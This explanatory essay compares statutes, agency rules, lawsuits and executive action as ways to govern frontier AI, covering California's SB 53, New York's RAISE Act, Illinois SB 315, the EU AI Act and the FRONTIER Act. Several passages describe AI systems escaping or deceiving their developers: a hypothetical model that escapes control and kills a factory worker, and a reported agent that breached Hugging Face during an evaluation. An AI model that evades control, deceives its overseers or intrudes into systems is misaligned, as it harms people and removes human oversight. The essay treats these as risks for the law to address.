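# Statutes, Agency Rules, Lawsuits and Executive Action as Ways to Govern Frontier AI

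## The four instruments and the tests of the rule of law

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers usually identify them by the computing power used to train them, by cost, or by the developer's revenue. Governments can control the companies behind these models through four legal instruments: statutes, agency rules, lawsuits and executive action. Executive action ranges from a presidential order to a phone call from an official. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball describes governing as setting rules for the use of systems and resources, enforcing those rules, settling disputes about them and holding violators to account. Under each instrument, different people do this work and are subject to different checks.

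Choosing among the four instruments is hardest once a model is on sale. Suppose officials believe that a released model can help an amateur break into hospital networks. They can enforce an existing statute that covers the problem, if one exists, or ask the legislature for a new one and wait. An agency can write a rule if a statute gives it power over the subject. A government lawyer can sue, and so can a hospital that has already been attacked. Officials can also order the company to withdraw the model, or pressure it until it does. In 2026, an export-control letter from the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model offline.

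In their ordinary American form the instruments differ as follows.

| Instrument | Who acts | Procedure | Whom the result covers | When it takes effect | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | Legislators vote; the President or governor signs, or legislators override a veto | Everyone who fits its terms | On the date in the text, normally for future conduct | Courts, for conflict with the Constitution and, for state law, with federal law |
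| Agency rule | An agency with power from a statute | Notice of a draft, public comment, a final text with reasons | Everyone who fits its terms | Usually 30 days or more after publication | Courts, under the Administrative Procedure Act and the statute behind the rule |
| Lawsuit | A private plaintiff, a state attorney general or a federal agency | Evidence and argument from both sides before a judge, sometimes a jury | The parties, and later defendants through precedent | At judgment, or earlier if the judge grants an injunction | Appeal courts |
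| Executive action: formal order | The President, a department or an agency | Whatever the law behind the order requires, which may be little | Anything from one company to a whole industry | Often at once | Courts, if an injured party sues |
| Executive action: informal pressure | Any official | None | The company the official contacts | When the company gives way | Courts, if an injured party can prove coercion |

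The categories overlap. Agencies mostly belong to the executive branch, but rulemaking has its own row because an agency must normally publish a draft and address the comments before a rule binds anyone. A suit by the Justice Department also starts with a decision by executive officials, but the defendant can argue its case to a judge before any judgment binds it. A statute usually needs an agency or a court to give it effect.

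Statutes are currently the most active of the four instruments, at least in the states. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by state lawmakers in 2025, nearly double the year before, and almost 150 enacted. These totals are a poor measure of frontier AI legislation because "AI legislation" covers laws with different aims. The press describes both Colorado's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act as landmark AI legislation, but the first targets bias in automated decisions and the second targets catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

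### Who holds power in the United States

Congress makes federal law but seldom writes the technical detail. It passes a framework statute that gives an agency a task and the power to make binding rules for carrying it out, which lawyers call delegation. The agency has only the power that the statute grants. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and nearly every statute has passed this test. Disputes over what the statute means cause agencies more trouble. Judges used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Court told them to decide the meaning themselves.

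According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), delegated lawmaking by the executive is fairly uncontroversial when it fills in the details of a programme that an elected legislature enacted. It becomes a problem when the executive uses it to enlarge its own power, because the government is then writing the rules for how it governs.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure for federal agencies. To make a binding general rule, an agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from the public, and publishes the final text with an explanation. Exceptions that matter for AI include military and foreign affairs functions, government contracts, and cases where the agency shows good cause to skip the comment period. The APA also lets courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority, violates the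 Constitution, or skips a required procedure. But only someone with a real injury can sue, normally only after the agency has reached a final decision, and a judge will usually dismiss the case as moot if the government withdraws the action first. Congress can also exempt particular kinds of decisions from review. The APA does not cover the President, so people challenging a presidential order sue the officials who carry it out.

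The President has no general power to legislate. An executive order needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Much of what an executive order does is tell departments how to use powers they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the underlying principle as a pair of opposite presumptions: a private person may do whatever the law does not expressly prohibit, while the state and its officials may act only where the law expressly authorises them. A department that wants an AI product withdrawn must therefore find a law that authorises the order, while the company needs no law permitting the product.

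States can pass their own laws on AI without a delegation from Congress, but valid federal law can displace those laws, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Federal law also preempts state law when a company cannot obey both, when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to legislate. A rule made within an agency's delegated power can also preempt state law, but an executive order that is not based on a statute generally cannot.

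### Fuller's eight requirements, and two more

Legal authority is only part of what people mean by the rule of law. Craig's *Formal and Substantive Conceptions of the Rule of Law* distinguishes two ways in which power can be arbitrary in form, whether the law's content is good or bad. In the first, a supposed rule has no legal basis. In the second, the legislature passes a law correctly but makes it too vague for anyone to plan around. A statute that let an official do whatever seemed best about AI would have the second fault, because the official's decisions would be authorised but companies would not know what to expect.

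In 1689 John Locke contrasted "established standing Laws" with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", and objected to the decrees because subjects could not know from one day to the next what to rely on. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out the best-known modern list of requirements for the rule of law in *The Morality of Law* (1964), after describing eight ways a lawgiver can fail. The AI examples below are not Fuller's.

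1. Generality. A rule addresses a class of people or acts, and does not single out a named party. The US Constitution applies the idea directly when it forbids bills of attainder, in which a legislature punishes a particular person or group. Frontier AI strains the requirement because, as Ball points out, only a small number of firms build these systems. A statute in general terms may cover five companies. It is still general if a sixth would come under it on reaching the same size.
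2. Publicity. People can find the rule. Officials can enforce a secret rule perfectly well, but the company on the receiving end has had no notice of what they expect.
3. Prospectivity. The rule governs what people do after its publication. A fine for having released a model last year, under a rule that dates from this year, fails.
4. Clarity. A numerical speed limit is clearer than a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In AI law a threshold in training compute resembles the first, and the duty of "reasonable care" that Colorado places on developers of high-risk systems resembles the second. Legal systems use both kinds of norm.
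5. Consistency. No two rules require contradictory acts, such as keeping a user's chat logs for inspectors and deleting the same logs for privacy.
6. Possibility of compliance. People are able to do what the rule requires. Ball gives a case that could fail here: developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot guarantee that its safeguards will survive, because anyone who has the weights can strip the safeguards out, often with little computing power.
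7. Stability. Lawmakers do not change the rule so often that nobody can plan. Frontier AI adds a wrinkle, since a fixed threshold covers more and more firms as the technology gets cheaper, although not a word of the text has changed.
8. Congruence between rule and enforcement. Officials apply the rule they announced, for the purpose they announced, to everyone who meets its terms.

Fuller's eight requirements are matters of degree, and a government can do well on six and poorly on two. Fuller was willing to say that a system was not law at all only in extreme cases like Nazi Germany, where judges disregarded the terms of the regime's own laws and the government used retroactive statutes to cure its legal irregularities. He also accepted that general rules do not suit every task of government, and that some tasks need what he called "managerial direction". Choosing a supplier looks more like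 management than legislation, so the eight requirements apply to it less directly.

An order to a single company does not automatically fail the first requirement either. Every legal system needs particular orders, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose account of the rule of law is probably the most influential after Fuller's, asked only that open, fairly stable general rules guide how they are made. Whether an order to an AI company meets this requirement therefore depends on whether it is based on a public rule, and on how much of the order's content that rule determines.

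Fuller's list concerns the form of rules, so it needs two procedural tests added to it, reasons and independent review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a longer list of procedures for anyone who faces a penalty, stigma or serious loss imposed by the government: a hearing before an impartial tribunal that applies existing law to evidence, a lawyer, a chance to confront witnesses and present arguments, and a decision with reasons that respond to those arguments. These procedures are usually defended on the ground that a person, unlike a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, has a point of view on how a rule applies to them. Formal and procedural tests depend on each other. A company can do little with a hearing if the rule is secret or keeps changing, and a clear public rule gives it little protection if nobody outside the agency can check whether the agency followed it.

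### Why these tests, and what they leave out

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1962; first published in 1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek justified the rule of law on the ground that it helps people plan. A government under the rule of law follows rules fixed and announced beforehand in all its actions, so that people can foresee "with fair certainty" how it will use its coercive powers and plan accordingly. Hayek was arguing against continuing the administrative direction of a war economy into peacetime. In later work he compared a general rule to a law of nature. Someone who plans around such a rule is hardly subject to another person's will, since the rule's maker did not know that he existed. On this view, a developer can treat a general licensing threshold as an engineer treats gravity, but cannot treat an order from an official who has that developer in mind the same way. Later administrative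 lawyers thought Hayek far too hostile to official discretion, which some defend as a way of doing justice in individual cases.

Fuller argued that judging people by unpublished or retrospective laws, or ordering them to do the impossible, is disrespectful because it treats their power to govern their own conduct as if it did not matter. This argument is somewhat weaker for corporations than for human beings. Hayek's argument applies more easily to corporations, because companies make plans.

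Raz agreed that law must be able to guide conduct, and from this he derived a list much like Fuller's, adding an independent judiciary and access to the courts. But he denied that meeting the list makes a law good. In a 1977 essay he compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife better at cutting, whatever someone means to cut. He wrote that an undemocratic system with racial segregation and religious persecution might, in principle, conform to the rule of law better than the Western democracies do. McIlwaine criticises this passage in *Denying Human Rights, Upholding the Rule of Law*.

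Many find that intolerable. The English judge Tom Bingham insisted that a state that savagely persecutes part of its own people does not observe the rule of law, even if it scrupulously follows its detailed statutes. Fuller suspected that coherence and goodness tend to go together, because even perverted regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into law. Raz himself later changed his view. In a passage that Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018) reproduces, he said the virtue of the rule of law lies in its tendency to secure a government that acts with the manifest intention of serving the governed.

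The narrow version is still the more useful one for disputes over AI. As Craig explains, Raz favored it because, if the rule of law meant the rule of good law, calling a measure a breach would only restate the speaker's political theory. In a dispute over a frontier model, the government and the company usually disagree about the danger. If a test first required them to agree on whether the government was right to act, they would be left with the same disagreement. Both sides can instead ask whether the rule was public, or whether a court could hear the case. Passing such a test does not show that a measure was wise. A harmful statute can satisfy every item on the list, and officials can fail most of the list while stopping a model they correctly judged dangerous. Raz also held that the rule of law is one virtue of a legal system among several, and may sometimes have to give way to other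 aims.

### Control before harm and after it

The timing of a control is separate from its legal form. Ex ante control applies before harm occurs, and ex post control responds afterwards. Curl and Rozenshtein class licensing, testing before deployment and restrictions on capabilities as ex ante, and incident reporting and duties to take down content as ex post. Tort liability, the duty to pay for harm one has wrongfully caused, has elements of both, because a company pays after the injury but the prospect of paying gives it a reason to prevent the injury.

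A statute can act ex ante, before harm occurs, or ex post, after it. An order to withdraw a model that has been on sale for a month is still ex ante if nobody has yet used it to hurt anyone. Ex post liability is different from retroactive law. A court that awards damages for last year's injury under a duty of care that already existed then is applying an existing rule, although it may be the first court to work out what the duty means for AI.

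The case for acting early is strongest where harm is fast or irreversible. If a deepfake goes viral in the last days of an election, nobody can reverse the result, and an attack on critical infrastructure may be over before a court can hear a case. But officials who act early have to predict the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses, and they may forbid much that is harmless. Waiting lets a society learn from real injuries and adjust its policy, but people suffer those injuries in the meantime.

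Ex ante and ex post control also differ in who pays first. Developers bear the initial cost of ex ante duties and typically pass it on to their customers. Under ex post control, victims bear the initial loss and must recover it through litigation that may be slow and expensive. Some victims never recover their losses, because they cannot afford a lawyer or because each person's loss is too small to be worth a suit even when the total is large. Curl and Rozenshtein expect an effective regime to need some combination of ex ante and ex post control.

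## Statutes written for frontier AI

Statutes written for frontier AI combine ex ante and ex post control in a similar way. Before releasing a model, a developer must publish how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and after a serious incident it must tell the government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of the American laws, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. None of the three state laws requires permission before a release. The European Union's AI Act is older and gives its regulator far more power over a model already on sale.

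### How SB 53 works

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which sets one threshold for training compute and another for revenue. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

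Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, this gives 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, so it knows by then whether the law will apply.

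The duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

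Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, listing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it weighs the risks before a release. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also send the Office a summary of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months.

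California's statute lists the subjects a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide how to address them, including how much risk is too much. A company can therefore comply without doing much if its framework commits it to little. The legislature reasoned in its findings that the main developers already published such frameworks voluntarily but reported inconsistently, and that a legal duty would make it possible to compare them. The duty to follow the framework also makes a company's policy enforceable in court.

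Only the state Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Because this requires a civil action, the company can defend itself before a judge and appeal. An employee who works on these risks can separately sue over retaliation for reporting a danger. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a developer with revenue of $400 million must publish transparency reports and report incidents but faces no penalty under the clause if it does neither.

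### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, as Davis Polk explain, and signed the final version in March 2026. It now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It differs mainly in who supervises developers and how fast they must report. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can adopt rules to implement the Act, as IRMI notes. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the department and pay a share of its costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The office and the Attorney General can both enforce the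 Act, and a company can challenge the office's decisions in state court.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the yearly audit as a compliance audit. The auditor checks whether the developer met its obligations, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass.

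The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed audits for SB 53 too, but only from 2030, to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditing time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 of September 2026 deal with the people who check AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend a lawsuit over an injury. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Both bills respond to a weakness of private auditing, which is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

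The EU AI Act imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its revenue. A provider must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no such risk. It must also test the model, protect it against theft, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents.

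The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California, which makes developers disclose information about their models to the public, with the EU, where similar information goes directly to regulators.

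### One developer under four laws

Suppose a developer that earned $2 billion in 2027 trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it in California, New York, Illinois and the EU in February 2028. At noon on 1 March, the developer discovers that the model has escaped its control and disabled a safety system in a factory, killing a worker. A death caused by loss of control counts as a critical safety incident in California and New York. Suppose also that Illinois and the EU treat it as reportable.

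| Law | Owed at or before release | Owed regularly | Incident report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework and transparency report | Summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services | Office of Emergency Services, by 16 March | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same documents, plus a disclosure statement to the Department of Financial Services | Summaries of internal-use risk and a share of the department's costs | The department's new office, by noon on 4 March | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
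| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework and transparency report | Summaries of internal-use risk to the state emergency agency, and a yearly outside audit | Emergency agency and Attorney General, by noon on 4 March | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission, technical documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training data | Testing, risk mitigation and cybersecurity | The Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | 3% of turnover, here $60 million |

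Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains. New York also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident occurred, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. California allows 15 days from discovery. All three states cut the time to 24 hours if the model might imminently kill or seriously injure someone. The EU text sets no number of days, but developers that have signed the voluntary Code of Practice have ten days to report a death.

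The developer would probably write one report within three days and send it to everyone, so California's longer deadline would make little difference. The penalties differ much more. California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.05% of this company's revenue, against 3% in the EU. Several violations could raise the American total, and publicity or a later lawsuit might cost the company more than the fine. Still, a $1 million fine would do little to deter a developer that expected a report to damage its business from withholding it.

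### The veto of SB 1047

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that failed. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks.

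Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

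Supporters answered the second objection by arguing that rules about high-risk settings work for hospitals and banks, which regulators already know about, but not for someone who uses a model to design a pathogen outside any regulated setting. In that case, they argued, only the developer can act beforehand. The first objection is harder to dismiss, although in 2024 the most capable models were also among those that took the most compute.

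At Newsom's request, a group of experts wrote a report that strongly emphasized transparency, and they published the final version in June 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report perhaps gave Wiener the go-ahead to put its findings into SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047.

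SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, so Newsom's complaint about size applies to it as well. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. SB 53 differs most in its duties, since it drops SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its audits. This suggests that SB 1047's heavier duties mattered more to the veto than its threshold did, although a law that provides only information is also less likely to create a false sense of security.

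### Thresholds that stop tracking danger

Newsom's first objection is an example of what the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock call governance misspecification in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024). A lawmaker who wants to control something hard to measure, such as danger, writes the rule in terms of something easier to measure, such as compute. If the second doesn't track the first, because of careless drafting or a change in the technology, a company can obey the rule while the risk goes unaddressed.

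This has already happened with export controls on chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, using a test that combined processing performance with the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia then sold the H800 in China, a version of its leading chip with slower connections that kept it under the limit. The department dropped the connection test a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought many H800s, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on them.

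DeepSeek's model also shows that compute is an imperfect measure of capability, because a model close to the frontier of its day would have fallen well below both California's and the EU's thresholds. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate. That is a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Those results do not prove that R1 is dangerous, so it is not an example of a catastrophic risk that the law missed.

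The revenue test has a similar defect. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations, and California still would not require a safety framework from it. Lawmakers chose the test to spare small companies, and it does spare most start-ups.

The definition of a reportable incident can also be too narrow for its purpose. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) recounts how an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. Under SB 53, theft of weights or loss of control is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which brings in the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Deception by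 a model counts only if the model deceived its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. An intrusion into another company's systems that injures nobody could therefore go unreported. The narrow definition keeps reports of minor faults from overwhelming the Office of Emergency Services, but it also excludes much of the early warning that the state wanted from reports.

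Defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a rough proxy, but ask what would replace it. If a law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, a developer would need to test a model thoroughly to find out whether the law required testing. Compute is known in advance, and outsiders can partly verify it. It may be good enough as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, provided that someone can correct the threshold.

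The laws differ in who can change their definitions and thresholds. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rule, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new statute, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. The European approach deals better with a model like R1, but it is somewhat less predictable, since a developer below the threshold cannot be certain of staying outside the stricter regime.

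### Slowness, lobbying and conflicting state laws

Wiener's SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026. The first American audit duty now starts in Illinois in 2028, almost four years after he introduced the bill. The EU has been slower. The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators were still negotiating the Act when ChatGPT appeared, and they added such duties. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

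Some of this delay is deliberate. Skadden note that the later start in Illinois gives developers time to build compliance programmes and align them with those for California and New York. A statute also needs no new vote for each new model. Once in force, SB 53 applied to every later model above its threshold, and a developer that discovers an imminent danger has 24 hours to report it. The slow part is deciding on a new duty, which a legislature is badly placed to do during an emergency.

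Lobbying can weaken a bill during that time. New York's original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final Act lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. It also dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In Utah, the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader in February 2026 that it viewed HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, as "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

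These cases do not establish how much lobbying achieves. Hochul's changes also brought New York closer to California, which helps companies that must obey both states' laws, and Utah's senators may have had their own doubts. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill, and he signed it anyway. Voters can at least compare successive drafts of a bill to see which duties were removed, even when they cannot see who asked for the change.

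Conflict between state laws is, so far, a smaller problem for frontier developers than the word "patchwork" suggests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois similar enough to form a national standard in practice. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, stresses the differences and calls New York's law another unique state standard. Both descriptions are fair, but the differences do not make the laws contradictory. A developer that reports within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, so these laws do not fail Fuller's requirement of consistency. Developers still have to prepare three sets of filings and employ staff to keep track of them.

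Other technology laws come closer to imposing contradictory requirements. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gives the example of online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also fears that states will define AI products differently. If many more states write frontier laws, they may not copy California as closely as New York and Illinois did. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, and New York's law has a similar provision.

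### Federal legislation in December 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Congress has spent much of the past two years arguing about whether to displace state AI laws, often before agreeing on what would replace them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

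In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers and preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within two weeks more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

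The sponsors narrowed the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below:

- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations publishes transparency reports and reports critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also publishes a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergoes a yearly compliance audit.
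- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, also hires a federally licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

The top tier goes further than Illinois because the verifier judges whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is more demanding than a compliance audit but much vaguer, and two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model. The spending test covers some heavily funded laboratories that California's revenue test misses, but not one with no revenue. The bill would also let a new official at the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them, which would be needed to cover a cheap but dangerous model.

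The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Judged by the rule-of-law tests, such an order would target a single company but would have a public legal basis, stated reasons and independent review.

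As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. States could keep their child safety laws, their general laws and their rules for the users of AI. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the bill ties the preemption to the federal duties, a drafting gap that one added sentence would fix. If a court struck down the federal transparency requirements, the ban on state requirements could survive, leaving neither the federal nor the state requirements in force.

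Schruers argues for preemption, saying that companies need one standard across 50 states and that small businesses suffer most from inconsistent rules. His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Fiefia opposes broad preemption, calling the states "laboratories of democracy" and saying that three years is a lifetime in AI. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which puts him closer to the FRONTIER Act than his opposition suggests. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary preemption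 resolve direct conflicts.

The midterm elections of November 2026 moved the debate towards Butler's position. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the FRONTIER Act a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. She has not released the text, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting his own testing and audit bill with a floor, and also wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends.

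A federal floor protects stricter state laws but gives up much of the uniformity that industry wants. Someone must also decide which law is more protective, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists this among the open questions. The comparison is hard when a state law has a faster reporting deadline than the federal law but a weaker audit requirement. The new majorities are also too small to pass a bill alone. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

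## Rules made by agencies

An agency with existing statutory authority can regulate AI without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. Defenders of rulemaking say it combines expertise with legality, because specialists write the rules while the statute, a public procedure and the courts constrain them. There is little record of agency rulemaking on frontier AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024 that developers report large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when a new president took office. In January 2025 BIS put export controls on some model weights, and four months later it announced it would not enforce them.

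### From statute to final rule

The 2024 proposal followed the usual early steps of agency rulemaking. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President collect information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Earlier executive orders had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, and Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the department to use it to collect information from AI developers. BIS began with a mandatory survey in January 2024, then drafted a rule to require regular reports.

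An agency normally sends a significant draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that circulates it to other departments. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under the proposal published on 11 September 2024, the duty would have applied to anyone planning, within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2024). It would also have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the training threshold in about twelve days.

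Under this proposal, a developer that planned in April to start a large run in September would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. BIS would then have sent questions about the security of the training process, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The developer would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours of work a year in total.

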